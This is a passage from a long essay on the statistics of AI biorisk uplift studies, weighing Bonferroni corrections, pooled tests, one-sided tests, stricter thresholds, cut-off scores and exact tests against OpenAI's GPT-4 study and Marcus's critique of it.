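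Rothman also objected to the assumption behind the policy, which he called the "universal null hypothesis", that chance is the first explanation for everything in the data. He thought this made little sense in empirical science, where researchers study a world full of real relationships, and that they should be willing to follow leads that may turn out to be wrong. Savitz and Olshan (1995), in *Multiple Comparisons and Related Issues in the Interpretation of Epidemiologic Data*, also called the concern with multiple comparisons unwarranted.

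Perneger (1998), in *What's wrong with Bonferroni adjustments*, added that correction makes the meaning of a result depend on what else the researchers tested. A difference in remission rates between two cancer treatments might be significant or not depending on whether they also measured quality of life. He found this absurd, since the evidence about remission is the same either way. He also saw no principled way to decide which tests to correct for together. Correcting for all the tests in a paper lets researchers escape correction by publishing one result at a time, while correcting for every test a scientist has ever run would make it impossible to publish anything.

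He preferred that researchers simply describe which tests they ran and why, and let readers judge.

Frane (2020), in *Misguided Opposition to Multiplicity Adjustment Remains a Problem*, replied to both authors. He was particularly annoyed by how people cited them, and listed nine papers that defended uncorrected tests with an identical sentence. His main correction was to Perneger's claim that a significant result after Bonferroni shows only that the groups differ somewhere, not where. The claim is wrong because Bonferroni limits the chance of any false positive however many of the null hypotheses are true. Researchers can therefore name the tasks with significant results, with at most a 5% chance that at least one of them is a false positive.

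Frane also denied that correction requires believing that chance explains everything. If only two null hypotheses are true, the chance of a false positive is nearly double the intended rate. He called the choice of family (the set of tests to correct together) "somewhat subjective, but not completely arbitrary", like the choice of sample size or alpha.

Frane is right about the mathematics, but his answer to the loss of statistical power works less well for uplift studies. He thinks researchers should deal with false negatives by recruiting enough people, not by tolerating more false positives. Uplift studies often can't recruit enough people. When a study can't be large enough, he advises making no firm claims until a bigger one confirms the pattern. That advice is sound, but it doesn't help a developer who has to decide about a release next month.

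Perneger accepted correction for repeated decisions, the setting for which Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson developed their theory of testing in the 1920s. He imagined a factory that tests a sample of light bulbs from each lot and discards the lot if too many are defective. An inspector who took 20 samples from each lot, and discarded the lot if any one sample failed, would throw away too many good lots without a correction. A developer that runs the same uplift study on every new model, and pauses if any task shows uplift, is in much the same position. It might prefer a different error rate, but it needs to know how often its procedure raises a false alarm.

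Fields differ in how strictly they correct for many comparisons. Pawitan and Sjölander describe how geneticists spent roughly two decades looking for links between single genes and diseases, few of which other researchers could replicate. When it became possible to test a million genetic variants at once, the field adopted a threshold of 0.00000005, which is 0.05 divided by a million. Geneticists knew they would miss real effects, but they had more leads than they could follow and had wasted years on false ones. Uplift researchers have few studies and no comparable history of false alarms, so the argument for such a strict threshold does not carry over easily.

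### "At least one task" and "this task"

Much of the disagreement goes away once researchers say whether their claim is about a whole family of hypotheses or about one hypothesis in it, a distinction Rubin (2024) draws in *Inconsistent Multiple Testing Corrections*.

If researchers use the invented results to claim that the model helps with *at least one* of the five tasks, any significant result would support the claim, so they have five chances to be wrong. Without a correction, the probability of a false claim is up to 23% if the tests are independent. Correcting for the five tests lowers the threshold to about 0.01, and the p-value of 0.004 for troubleshooting meets it.

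If they instead claim that the model helps with *culturing*, only the culturing test bears on the claim, and their chance of a false positive is 5% no matter how many other tasks they tested. In Rubin's view, the p-value of 0.028 is significant and needs no correction. He calls it an inconsistent correction when researchers lower the threshold to protect a claim about the family but then discuss only the individual results, losing power for no benefit.

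Researchers might also claim that the model helps with *every* task, for example because a real project would fail if any step did. No correction is necessary here either. If the model makes no difference to one of the tasks, researchers can make the claim only if the test for that task gives a false positive, which happens at most 5% of the time. But the power is very low. With a 55% chance of detecting uplift on each of five independent tasks, the chance of detecting it on all five is about 5%.

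Rubin's rule is clear when researchers choose the task in advance, but more contentious when they choose it after looking at the results. Rubin (2026), in *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach*, considers a researcher who tests 20 hypotheses, finds one significant result and reports only that. He holds that the error rate for the reported hypothesis is still 5%, because it was tested only once. The philosopher Deborah Mayo and others in what he calls the error statistical approach would put it at 64%, the probability of getting at least one significant result from 20 independent tests when none of the effects is real.

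Both figures are correct, but they answer different questions. Mayo's seems more relevant to someone who has to act on the report, because the claim is about one task but the researcher would have reported whichever task came out significant. Rubin accepts that hiding the other 19 results can mislead readers about the finding itself, even if it doesn't change the error rate as he defines it.

The distinction also applies to negative findings, where it is easier to miss. After a Bonferroni correction, the researchers in the example would report no significant uplift on culturing. A reader who cared only about culturing, and had said so beforehand, would call the same p-value of 0.028 significant, and neither would have made an arithmetical error. Reporting only the corrected result therefore gives that reader the wrong answer. Both can work out the answer to their own question if the report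 lists the uncorrected p-values and the number of tests.

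## Whether the correction belonged in the OpenAI study

In his newsletter in February 2024, Marcus argued that OpenAI did not need to correct for multiple comparisons in its study, and that doing so had led it to under-report a significant result. He called this the opposite of p-hacking, in which researchers try many tests and overstate a weak finding. He thought OpenAI had probably made an honest mistake.

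The dispute matters because other researchers have relied on the corrected result. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) lists OpenAI's finding as "No statistically significant uplift" in a table of earlier studies. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues concluded that the language models available at the time did not meaningfully increase the risk of someone planning and carrying out a biological attack, compared with the internet alone.

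OpenAI's researchers do not appear to have replied to Marcus in public, and no statistician seems to have published a detailed assessment. The nearest thing to an outside account is Walsh's article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that March. He reported that critics mainly objected to the correction, but did not say whether he agreed. He added that the same score differences could have been significant with many more participants, and Marcus made a similar point. Both are right about the arithmetic, but a larger study would also produce a new estimate of the gain, which might be smaller.

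### Whether accuracy was the obvious question

Marcus accepts the Bonferroni correction for what he calls fishing expeditions, in which scientists run many unrelated tests with no clear hypothesis and report whatever turns up. He thinks OpenAI's study was nothing like that, because it was obvious in advance that the question was whether using a language model makes people more accurate. In his view, answering that one question takes a single test, so no correction is needed.

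Some of what OpenAI wrote supports him. It listed accuracy first among its measures, described its main finding as an uplift in "accuracy", and counted high scores by accuracy alone. Perneger's general objection to corrections also applies. Whether the experts' gain in accuracy counts as significant depends partly on whether OpenAI also timed them, even though the timings are not evidence about accuracy.

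But OpenAI's stated aim was broader. It wanted to know whether GPT-4 improved access to dangerous information, and it chose five measures without naming a primary outcome. Someone could make a good case for completeness as the primary outcome, since a plan without practical details is not much use. The study also had two cohorts, and a reader worried about novices would have cared more about the students.

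Marcus wrote after the results were out, and choosing a measure at that point is a form of selection. He picked accuracy, and the experts' average gain of 0.88 points in accuracy was the largest of the four that OpenAI reported for accuracy and completeness. He may well have made that choice without seeing any data, but nobody can check.

That selection raises the chance of a false positive. Suppose researchers add up each person's scores over the five tasks, giving one total per measure. Five measures and two cohorts make ten tests. Suppose also that GPT-4 had no effect and the researchers reported whichever result looked best, without correction. They would find "significant" uplift about 40% of the time if the tests were independent, and about 30% of the time if the five measures had a correlation of 0.5 within each cohort. A Bonferroni correction for the ten tests would lower the significance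 threshold from 0.05 to 0.005.

Marcus is right that OpenAI did not have to correct for about 50 comparisons, because it did not have to test every task separately. His claim that it had only one comparison to make is weaker. Ten seems reasonable for someone who wants to test all five measures in both cohorts, while one is reasonable only for someone who decided beforehand to test accuracy and to handle the cohorts in one particular way.

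There is also a case for OpenAI's approach. In *Some Desirable Properties of the Bonferroni Correction*, VanderWeele and Mathur (2018) concede that the correction is conservative and that more powerful methods exist, but still defend reporting results by its standard, perhaps alongside other metrics. OpenAI did roughly this, giving the corrected conclusion in the main text and the uncorrected one in footnote C. However, it left out the numbers readers would need to apply their own standard.

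Marcus's proposed follow-up study would avoid the problem. He wanted a larger group of experts and a single preregistered test, which the researchers would put on record before collecting the data. Nobody could then accuse either side of choosing a test to get the result it wanted.

### How a single overall test works

*Istore*, a paper on trials for rare diseases, where participants are also scarce, distinguishes two ways to handle several outcomes. Researchers can test each outcome separately and then combine the results, which requires a correction if a significant result on any one outcome would count as success. Or they can combine the outcomes first and run one test. OpenAI tested the outcomes separately in its appendix, while Marcus wanted a single combined test.

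The simplest combined test averages each person's five accuracy scores, then compares the two groups with an ordinary t-test. For the 50 experts, that means 25 averages per group. Marcus expected this test to be significant, and footnote C supports him, although OpenAI does not make clear which cohort the footnote refers to.

The statistician Peter O'Brien developed a more careful version. If scores on one task vary much more than scores on another, that task will dominate a plain average. *MAVTgsa*, a paper on software for gene studies, describes how the analyst prevents this by first standardising each outcome, subtracting its overall mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The analyst then combines the standardised scores and compares the groups using a t-distribution with *n*₁ + *n*₂ − 2 degrees of freedom, which is 48 for 25 experts per group.

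The same test can start from the separate t-statistics, each of which is a gap between the groups divided by its standard error. *Monte Carlo simulation of OLS and linear mixed model inference* gives the formula, which simplifies if every pair of the *m* outcomes has the same correlation *ρ*:

*t*(overall) = (*t*₁ + *t*₂ + … + *t*ₘ) / √(*m* + *m*(*m* − 1)*ρ*)

Suppose each of five tasks has a t-statistic of 1.5, for a one-sided p-value of about 0.07. None is significant, even without a correction. If the correlation is 0.5, the overall statistic is

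7.5 / √(5 + 20 × 0.5) = 7.5 / √15 ≈ 1.94,

which has a p-value of about 0.03. Five weak results that all point the same way add up to a significant one.

O'Brien proposed two other versions, which *A prediction‐based test for multiple endpoints* lists with the first. One is a rank-sum test, in which the analyst ranks all participants on each outcome, adds up each person's ranks and compares the groups. This suits OpenAI's accuracy scale, where one early mistake could lose someone most of the points and might therefore distort the average.

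The other version weights each outcome according to its correlations with the rest, so that two nearly identical outcomes don't count twice. *Efficiency of multivariate tests in trials in progressive supranuclear palsy*, which concerns a rare brain disease, warns that this version can produce too many false positives in small samples. Its weights can also become negative, and then a better score on some task would count as evidence against uplift. With 25 people per group, equal weights seem safer.

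### Mixed models and the number of people

A mixed model keeps the individual answers instead of averaging them. In its simplest form, the analyst assumes that

score = usual score for the task + effect of GPT-4 + the person's own level + noise.

The model includes each person's level as a random effect, to account for the tendency of someone who does well on one task to do well on the others. When everyone finishes every task, the model gives the same result as a t-test on people's averages. It is more useful when some answers are missing, as they were for the two participants who ran out of time.

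The random effect is essential because the 50 experts produced 250 accuracy scores, and a t-test on all 250 would treat them as if they came from different people. If the tasks had a correlation of 0.5, the standard error would be too small by a factor of √3, and a test with a nominal false positive rate of 5% would have an actual rate of about 17%. Marcus proposed that OpenAI "simply collapsed all the measurements of accuracy" before testing. That test is sound if he meant averaging each person's scores, but not if he meant pooling all the scores.

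Marcus also quoted an unnamed academic who recommended an analysis of covariance (ANCOVA), which compares groups after adjusting for other differences between participants. The academic expected it to show a "massively significant" effect. This adjustment increases power if those differences predict participants' scores. OpenAI examined one such difference, how often participants had used language models before, and found that it had no effect on their average accuracy. It's therefore unclear where the extra power would come from, although other background variables might have been more useful.

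More complicated models can also bring multiple comparisons back. Cramer, van Ravenzwaaij and colleagues (2013) point out in *Hidden Multiplicity in Multiway ANOVA* that an analysis with two factors contains three tests. Here, the factors would be cohort and access to GPT-4, and the analyst would test whether GPT-4 made a difference, whether experts differed from students, and whether GPT-4 helped one cohort more than the other. The chance of at least one false positive across the three tests is 14%, compared with 5% for a single test. This is harmless if the analyst has said in advance that only the effect of GPT-4 counts.

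### Why averaging increases power

Part of any score is luck, such as a lucky search or a question on a familiar topic. Averaging several tasks cancels some of the luck, but it keeps the whole effect of the model if the model helps equally with each task. If every task has a standard deviation of 1 and every pair has a correlation of *ρ*, the standard deviation of the average of *m* tasks is

√((1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*) / *m*).

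For five tasks and a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation of the average is √(3/5) ≈ 0.77 times that of a single task. An uplift of 0.5 standard deviations on each task therefore becomes 0.5 / 0.77 ≈ 0.65 standard deviations of the average, because the raw gain is the same but there is less noise around it.

The next table gives the power to detect that uplift with 25 people per group, a one-sided test and a threshold of 0.05, using the normal approximation.

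| Correlation between tasks | Standard deviation of the average | Standardised effect on the average | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 1.12 | 99% |
| 0.3 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 85% |
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 74% |
| 0.8 | 0.92 | 0.55 | 61% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 55% |

With a correlation of 0.5, the overall test has a 74% chance of detecting the uplift, compared with 55% for a test of a single task.

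Testing the tasks separately gives less power. At a correlation of 0.5 and the 0.001 threshold for 50 comparisons, the chance that at least one of the five accuracy tests is significant is about 28%. Correcting only for the five tasks would raise that chance to about 62%. So most of OpenAI's loss of power came from correcting for the other measures and the other cohort, and a smaller part came from splitting accuracy into five tests.

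### What an overall test can miss

These figures assume that the model helps equally with everything, which favours the overall test. *Multiple Hypotheses Testing Procedures in Clinical Trials and Genomic Studies* describes a simple sum as the test with the best worst-case power when all the effects have the same sign. The sum is a poor choice when one effect is large and the others are zero.

Suppose a model doesn't help with four stages of a biological attack but raises scores on the fifth by one standard deviation. Averaged over the five tasks, the gain is 0.2 standard deviations of a single task's score, or about 0.26 standard deviations of the average score. The overall test would detect the gain 23% of the time, while a separate test of the fifth task, with a Bonferroni correction for five tests, would detect it 89% of the time.

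Pooling the five stages has a serious limitation in a safety study. An attacker who can already manage four of them needs help only with the fifth, and an average over all five would hide that help. OpenAI therefore had good reason to examine each stage separately. However, its accuracy results were fairly consistent across tasks, so pooling suited this study better than it might suit another.

The analyst also has to choose which outcomes to combine. The 0.88 points is an average of one measure, accuracy, over five tasks, although Marcus described it as an average "across 5 different measures". Combining all five measures would be a different test and probably a worse one, because the analyst would have to decide whether finishing faster counts as uplift, and any measure that GPT-4 did not affect would dilute the combined effect.

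For example, suppose GPT-4 improved people's total scores for accuracy and completeness by 0.5 standard deviations each but had no effect on the other three measures, and all the correlations were 0.5. A test that combined all five measures would have 23% power, while one that combined only accuracy and completeness would have 65%. An analyst who chose between the two after seeing the data would be selecting a favourable result, as would one who chose among separate tests.

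Researchers can test both one overall question and several specific ones if they plan ahead. They can run the overall test first, at the full 0.05 level, and if it is significant, use Holm's procedure on the separate tasks to find where the uplift was. The chance of any false positive stays at or below 5%, because the overall test limits it if GPT-4 made no difference on any task, and Holm's procedure limits it otherwise. The drawback is that researchers may miss a large effect on one task because the overall test isn't significant.

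Researchers with a strong interest in individual stages could instead split the alpha, with 0.025 for the overall test and 0.025 for the five tasks together. That would lower the power of the overall test in the earlier example from 74% to about 63%, but keep a good chance of detecting a large effect on a single stage.

### Five tasks out of five

Marcus had another argument, which needed no t-test. On each of the five tasks, more experts with GPT-4 than without it scored at least 8 out of 10 for accuracy. If the model made no difference, he reasoned, each task would be like a coin toss, and the chance of five tosses landing the same way as predicted is

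(1/2)⁵ = 1/32 ≈ 3%.

"Even by that crude measure, the result is significant," he wrote.

Unlike coin tosses, these five results are not independent, because they came from the same 50 people. If chance assigned better biologists to one group, that group would have an advantage on all five tasks. The probability that a given group has the higher average score on all five by chance is about 10% if the correlation between tasks is 0.3, exactly 1 in 6 if it is 0.5, and about 29% if it is 0.8.

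Those figures probably overstate how likely Marcus's pattern was to arise by chance. He was counting people above a cut-off, and such counts are usually less correlated than the scores behind them. The groups can also tie, which makes a lead in every comparison less likely by chance. The true probability could be closer to 1 in 32 than to 1 in 6, but he had no basis for assuming complete independence, and he noticed the pattern after looking at the results.

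The academic he quoted made a similar argument from the average scores, where nine of the ten comparisons (five tasks in each cohort) favoured GPT-4. With ten independent coins, the chance of at least nine heads is 11/1024, or about 1%. If the tasks have a correlation of 0.5 within each cohort, every number of wins from none to five is equally likely, with a probability of 1/6. The chance of at least nine wins out of ten is then

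(1/6)² + 2 × (1/6)² = 3/36,

or about 8%. The pattern is still suggestive, but it is far from "massively significant".

OpenAI had already run a better test of the pattern Marcus noticed. It counted how many tasks each participant completed with a score above the cut-off, then compared the groups' counts using a t-test and a Mann-Whitney U test. This correctly treats people as the independent units. The experts' gain was not significant, although OpenAI described the effect sizes as "moderately large". So the coin-toss argument overstates the evidence in the data Marcus applied it to. With only 25 people per group, OpenAI's non-significant result is not very reassuring either.

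### Which corrections the result could have survived

OpenAI's appendix names the tests for the separate tasks, but not the test behind the claim in footnote C, which is central to the dispute. Marcus's complaint about the missing test and p-value is therefore fair for that claim.

Without the p-value, readers can only work out what the experts' scores would have to look like for the 0.88-point gain to pass various significance thresholds. The table assumes a comparison of each person's average score over the five tasks, with 25 people per group, using the normal approximation.

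| What the analyst wants to know | Tests | Threshold | The gain passes if the standard deviation is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did GPT-4 improve experts' accuracy? | 1 | 0.05 | 1.9 points |
| Did it improve accuracy in either cohort? | 2 | 0.025 | 1.6 points |
| Did it improve any of the five measures among experts? | 5 | 0.01 | 1.3 points |
| Did it improve any of the five measures in either cohort? | 10 | 0.005 | 1.2 points |

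If footnote C refers to the experts, it settles only the first row. Suppose experts' scores on a single task had a standard deviation of 2 points, and scores on different tasks had a correlation of 0.5. The standard deviation of their average scores would be about 1.55, so the gain would pass in the first two rows and fail in the last two. If the standard deviation per task were 1.5 points instead, the standard deviation of the averages would be about 1.16, and the gain would pass in all four rows. Both per-task standard deviations are plausible for a ten-point scale.

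OpenAI's null result therefore depended on how it divided up the question, and outsiders can't tell from the published summary how strict a correction the gain in total accuracy would have survived.

Knowing the missing p-value would narrow the disagreement considerably. If it were 0.002, the experts' gain would remain significant after a correction for all ten total scores, and it would hardly matter whether accuracy had been the obvious question. If it were 0.03, the gain would not be significant even after a correction for just the two cohorts, and Marcus would have to argue that OpenAI had set out to test only the experts' accuracy.

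## One-sided tests, exact tests, cut-off scores and stricter thresholds

Other choices besides the correction for multiple comparisons can also hide uplift. Analysts decide whether to test for a difference in one direction or both, how strict a threshold to start from, and whether to compare average scores or the number of people who reach a cut-off. If they compare counts, they also have to choose among several tests. In the earlier example, with 25 people per group and a true effect of *d* = 0.5, a one-sided test of the average scores at 0.05 has 55% power.

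### One direction or both

A one-sided test is used to detect a difference in one stated direction, such as higher scores with the model. A two-sided test covers both directions and splits alpha between them, allowing a 2.5% false-positive rate in each. The observed gap must then exceed 1.96 standard errors instead of 1.645, or 1.11 points on the ten-point scale instead of 0.93. Power falls from 55% to 42%, and reaching 80% power takes 63 people per group instead of 50.

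The two-sided p-value is usually twice the one-sided one. Cox (1982), in *Statistical significance tests*, gives an example with 60 preferences for one option and 40 for another. The one-sided p-value is 0.029 and the two-sided p-value is 0.057, so the result is significant at 0.05 only with the one-sided test. Cox regarded the choice between the two tests as largely a matter of convention.

Most fields use two-sided tests by convention. *Changes in methodological study characteristics in psychology between 2010-2021* found an explicit one-sided test in only 4% of articles, although most articles did not state a direction. Yet most researchers expect a particular direction. *Determining the power of a 1-sided z-test* cites reviews of more than 490 publications in which over 90% of the hypotheses were directional, and argues that it makes little sense to reserve half of the false positives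 for a direction nobody predicted.

Expecting an effect in one direction is a weak reason to use a one-sided test, though, because researchers can be wrong. The medical statisticians Martin Bland and Douglas Altman proposed a better criterion in 1994, which the encyclopedia article *Null hypothesis* quotes. They thought a one-sided test was appropriate when a large difference in the unexpected direction would lead to the same action as no difference. *A randomized, controlled, prospective trial to evaluate the haemostatic effect of Lyostypt* applies this criterion to a new product for stopping bleeding during surgery. Surgeons would keep using the standard product if the new one turned out to be worse or no different.

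Parmar, Sydes and Morris (2016), in *How do you design randomised trials for smaller populations?*, make the same argument about most trials of new treatments. They add that researchers who use a two-sided 5% test but would act only on a benefit are in effect using a one-sided 2.5% test.

Uplift studies meet this criterion well, because only a finding of uplift changes the developer's decision. The developer will probably release the model whether the study finds no uplift or finds that the model makes people worse at planning a biological attack.

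The one-sided test in an uplift study checks for an effect in the harmful direction, so the usual objection to one-sided tests, which comes from medicine, doesn't apply. *One-Sided Versus Two-Sided Testing*, a textbook chapter, argues that doctors who test only for benefit are ignoring the possibility of harm. The uplift test is more like a test of whether a drug causes more side effects than a placebo, which *Hypothesis testing, type I and type II errors* gives as an example of a suitable one-sided test.

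A two-sided test can also detect when a model hinders its users, but evaluators can learn most of this from a two-sided confidence interval, without making uplift harder to detect. Hong and colleagues found that models frequently gave novices incorrect DNA sequences and reagents. If a model lowered scores by half a standard deviation, a two-sided test would detect this 42% of the time, while a one-sided test for uplift would give only a non-significant result. Evaluators would want to know about the drop because a determined attacker might be able to fix its cause, such as poor prompting or time wasted on refusals.

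OpenAI's use of one-sided t-tests did not cause its null result. Two-sided tests with the same correction for 50 comparisons would have reduced the study's power to detect a medium-sized effect on any one measure from 9% to about 6%.

*Statistical fallacies in orthopedic research* expresses the common view that an unnecessary two-sided test "does not do much harm", although it may miss some real differences. In an uplift study, those differences are the danger the researchers are trying to detect.

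### A threshold of 0.005

Some researchers want a stricter threshold even for a single test. *Redefine statistical significance* (Benjamin, Berger and colleagues, 2017) proposed lowering the default from 0.05 to 0.005 for claims of new discoveries and calling results between the two "suggestive".

Benjamin and colleagues were mainly concerned with how many published discoveries are false. Suppose scientists test 1,100 hypotheses, of which 100 are true, matching the prior odds of 1:10 that they suggest for psychology experiments. At a significance threshold of 0.05, about 50 of the 1,000 false hypotheses will produce a significant result. Even if the scientists detect all 100 true effects, 50 of their 150 discoveries, or a third, will be false. At 0.005, only about five discoveries would be false, or about 5% of the total.

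They also argued that a p-value of 0.05 is weaker evidence than it looks. A Bayes factor measures how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another. Under the assumptions they considered reasonable, a two-sided p-value of 0.05 corresponds to a Bayes factor of only about 2.5 to 3.4 in favour of an effect. If the odds were 10:1 against an effect beforehand, they are still at least 3:1 against it afterwards. A p-value of 0.005 corresponds to a Bayes factor of about 14 to 26.

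Replication projects offered some support for a stricter threshold of 0.005. In psychology, 50% of results with an original p-value below 0.005 replicated, compared with 24% of those between 0.005 and 0.05. In experimental economics, the figures were 85% and 44%.

Lakens, Adolfi and colleagues (2018), in *Justify your alpha*, agreed that 0.05 should not be universal but objected to replacing it with another arbitrary number. They thought the replication figures might partly reflect p-hacking, which tends to produce results just below 0.05. They also pointed out that the difference between the two replication rates in psychology had a p-value of 0.015, which counts as only suggestive evidence under the proposed standard.

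Lakens and colleagues wanted researchers to choose alpha for each study and justify it before collecting data. The best alpha might be higher or lower than 0.05, depending on how harmful the errors would be and how hard it is to recruit participants. They also wanted researchers to stop using the label "statistically significant".

In the example, a two-sided test at 0.005 has about 15% power. A one-sided test has 21%, the same as after a correction for ten comparisons. To make up for the lost power, Benjamin and colleagues proposed recruiting about 70% more people. For a two-sided test with 80% power, that means 107 people per group instead of 63. For a one-sided test, Lakens and colleagues put the increase at 88%. They warned that such increases are hardest for studies whose participants are difficult to find. That includes studies that need biologists with PhDs who pass a background check.

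The argument for a 0.005 threshold doesn't carry over to warnings, because it is about how far to trust a significant result. People who use an uplift study to justify a release are usually relying on a non-significant one. Suppose developers test 1,000 models, half of which are dangerous, with an uplift of 0.5 standard deviations, and half of which give no uplift. With one-sided tests at 0.05, about 700 models show no significant uplift, and about 32% of those are dangerous. With two-sided tests at 0.005, 46% of the models that show no significant uplift are dangerous. That is close to the 50% chance that a given model was dangerous before the study, so a non-significant result at the stricter threshold gives the developer almost no evidence that a model is safe.

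The prior odds are also likely to be higher than 1:10, a guess that may suit surprising hypotheses in psychology. A model trained on a great deal of biology would be expected to help someone answer questions about biology. If the odds are even and power is 55%, only about 8% of results significant at 0.05 would be false positives.

Benjamin and colleagues wrote that their proposal was about "standards of evidence, not standards for policy action", and they listed the relative harm of false positives and false negatives among the reasons for fields to set different thresholds. Anyone who cites them to justify a stricter test for dangerous uplift is going beyond what they proposed, though the recent guidelines for AI trials might encourage people to do so. If the gain in total accuracy that OpenAI measured had a two-sided p-value between 0.005 and 0.05, Benjamin and colleagues would have called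 it suggestive evidence of uplift, which sounds more worrying than "not statistically significant".

### Counting people above a cut-off

OpenAI counted the people who scored at least 8 out of 10 for accuracy, which turns a ten-point score into a pass or a fail. If the model raises a person's score from 3 to 7, the count does not change.

Parmar and colleagues rank outcomes by how much information they contain, with continuous scores at the top and pass-or-fail outcomes at the bottom. They say splitting scores into two categories always increases the sample size needed. Marcus made the same criticism of OpenAI's cut-off score of 8, and called the number arbitrary.

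The loss of statistical power depends on where the cut-off is. In the example, the control group averages 5 with a standard deviation of 2, and the model raises the average to 6. If scores follow a normal curve, three analyses give the following results.

| Analysis | Control group passing | Group with the model passing | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare average scores | – | – | 55% |
| Count scores of at least 5 | 50% | 69% | 39% |
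| Count scores of at least 8 | 7% | 16% | 28% |

A cut-off at 8 reduces power more because few people in either group reach it, so the comparison depends on a handful of participants. The loss is about the same as from dropping 16 of the 25 people in each group and comparing the average scores of the remaining nine.

OpenAI still had a good reason to use a cut-off score. In principle, only a score of 10 meant that a participant had completed that step of creating a threat, but OpenAI judged that scores close to 10 were also concerning. Raising a hundred people from 2 to 4 might improve the average considerably without enabling any of them to complete the step. Counting the participants who reach the cut-off shows how many came close to success, which an average doesn't show.

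A cut-off can even increase power if the model helps a few people a lot. Suppose it makes no difference to 80% of its users but raises the other 20% to a score of 9. The average goes up by 0.8 points, which a test of average scores would detect about 36% of the time. The share of people scoring at least 8 goes up from 7% to 25%, which a test of the counts would detect about 56% of the time. This pattern is plausible, since some people are much better at using models than others.

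OpenAI also tried other cut-offs. A cut-off of 7 gave similar results to 8, but higher cut-offs were of little use because hardly anyone scored 9 or 10 except on the ideation task. The similar results support the choice of 8 but don't show how scores relate to real danger. Marcus pointed out that a real group, with more time and more people, could also learn from its mistakes. Someone who scored 6 in the study might reach 10 in those conditions.

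A pass mark can also hide a consistent pattern of smaller gains. In Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, similar shares of both groups finished the core workflow. But when the researchers broke four tasks into 22 steps, more people in the group with models had completed the step in 21 of the 22 cases. A study that recorded only final success would have missed this pattern, although it is weaker evidence than it may seem because the steps within a task are not independent.

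It seems best to report both the average and the count, and to say in advance which one matters most. The average is better for detecting that a model helps at all, but the count is closer to what a decision-maker wants to know.

### Fisher's test, Barnard's test and the z-test

Once researchers have turned scores into passes and failures, they need a test for comparing two proportions. When there are few passes, different tests can give quite different answers. The best example in OpenAI's study is the formulation task. Marcus noted that one of the 25 experts without GPT-4 reached the cut-off and four of the 25 with it did, which he described as a fourfold increase in the chance of success.

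**Fisher's exact test** takes the total of five passes as fixed. If GPT-4 makes no difference, those five passes are equally likely to belong to any of the 50 experts. The probability that exactly four of them fall in the GPT-4 group is

25 × 12,650 / 2,118,760 ≈ 0.149,

where 12,650 is the number of ways to choose four people from 25, and 2,118,760 is the number of ways to choose five from 50. The probability that all five fall in the GPT-4 group is about 0.025. The one-sided p-value is therefore 0.149 + 0.025 ≈ 0.17.

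**A z-test** divides the gap between the two proportions by its standard error. The gap is 16% − 4% = 12 percentage points. The pass rate for both groups together is 10%, which gives a standard error of

√(0.1 × 0.9 × 2/25) ≈ 0.085,

or 8.5 points. The gap is 1.41 standard errors, for a one-sided p-value of about 0.08, less than half of Fisher's.

Fisher's test gives a higher p-value because it can produce only a few different p-values. With five passes in total, the GPT-4 group can have zero to five of them. The p-value is 0.025 if the group has all five and 0.17 if it has four, with no possible value in between. An analyst who sets a 5% limit on false positives therefore gets a rate of 2.5%.

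A test is conservative when its actual false positive rate is lower than the stated one. If the true pass rate were 10% in both groups, Fisher's test at 0.05 would give a false positive only about 1.4% of the time, so the analyst would be using a much stricter threshold than intended, usually without knowing it. The z-test's rate would be slightly too high, at about 5.6%. This is why statisticians distrust the z-test when passes are rare, and why Hong and colleagues replaced their planned z-test with Fisher's.

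**Barnard's exact test**, which OpenAI used, fixes only the size of each group. The total number of passes can vary, as it would if researchers repeated the study. This allows 26 × 26 = 676 possible results instead of six, so the p-value can move in much smaller steps. The probability of each result depends on the true pass rate, which is unknown, so the test calculates the p-value at every possible rate and keeps the highest. Its common form, which ranks results by their z-statistic, gives a p-value of about 0.12 for the formulation task.

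| Test | One-sided p-value for 1 against 4 | Passes needed to beat 0 of 25 at 0.05 | Power if the true rates are 4% and 16% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher's | 0.17 | 5 | 22% |
| Barnard's | 0.12 | 3 | 38% |
| z-test | 0.08 | 3 | 44% |

*A discussion on significance indices for contingency tables under small sample sizes* found the same order. Fisher's test was the least powerful of the three, Barnard's was second, and the chi-square test, which is equivalent to a two-sided z-test, was the most powerful.

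Statisticians have argued for more than 70 years about whether to fix the total number of successes (Choi, Blume and Dupont, 2015, *Elucidating the Foundations of Statistical Inference with 2 x 2 Tables*). Fisher's supporters say that the total contains almost no information about the difference between the groups, so fixing it loses little. Barnard argued that when two groups each have their own probability of success, the analyst should treat them as two separate samples. An uplift study fits Barnard's description, since researchers decide how many people to recruit but not how many will pass.

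Choi and colleagues largely agree with Fisher about the loss of information and blame the p-value for the problem. They analysed a table with one success out of ten in one group and five out of ten in the other, and got six p-values from 0.049 to 0.143. They prefer likelihood ratios, which compare how probable the data are under two hypotheses. For the formulation task, the result is about 2.9 times as probable with pass rates of 4% and 16% as with a rate of 10% in both groups. That is weak evidence, particularly because 4% and 16% are the rates that fit the data best.

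The formulation result isn't significant under any of the three tests, even at 0.05 without correction. So OpenAI's choice of test didn't hide a significant result, and the test it chose was better than Fisher's. Marcus's "four times" is arithmetically correct, but the ratio would have been two if one more person in the control group had passed. He also chose this task after seeing the results for all of them. An approximate 95% interval for the difference runs from a loss of 4 percentage points to a gain of 28, which is compatible with GPT-4 having no effect or a very alarming one.

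With a corrected threshold of 0.001, even Barnard's test would not help much. If nobody in the control group passed, nine of the 25 people with the model would have to pass for the difference to be significant under Fisher's test or either of the other two. A model could raise a group of experts' chance of near-complete success from zero to one in four, and the study would probably report no significant difference.

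### Which choice costs the most

The table ranks the choices by their power in the example. Each row describes a change to the one-sided test of average scores at the 0.05 level. The figures for cut-off scores use exact probabilities for the counts, and the others use the normal approximation.

| Choice | Power | Loss in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | – |
| Two-sided test | 42% | 13 |
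| Cut-off at 8, z-test | 28% | 27 |
| Cut-off at 8, Barnard's test | 23% | 32 |
| Threshold of 0.005 | 21% | 34 |
| Threshold of 0.005, two-sided test | 15% | 40 |
| Cut-off at 8, Fisher's test | 14% | 41 |
| Correction for 50 comparisons | 9% | 46 |

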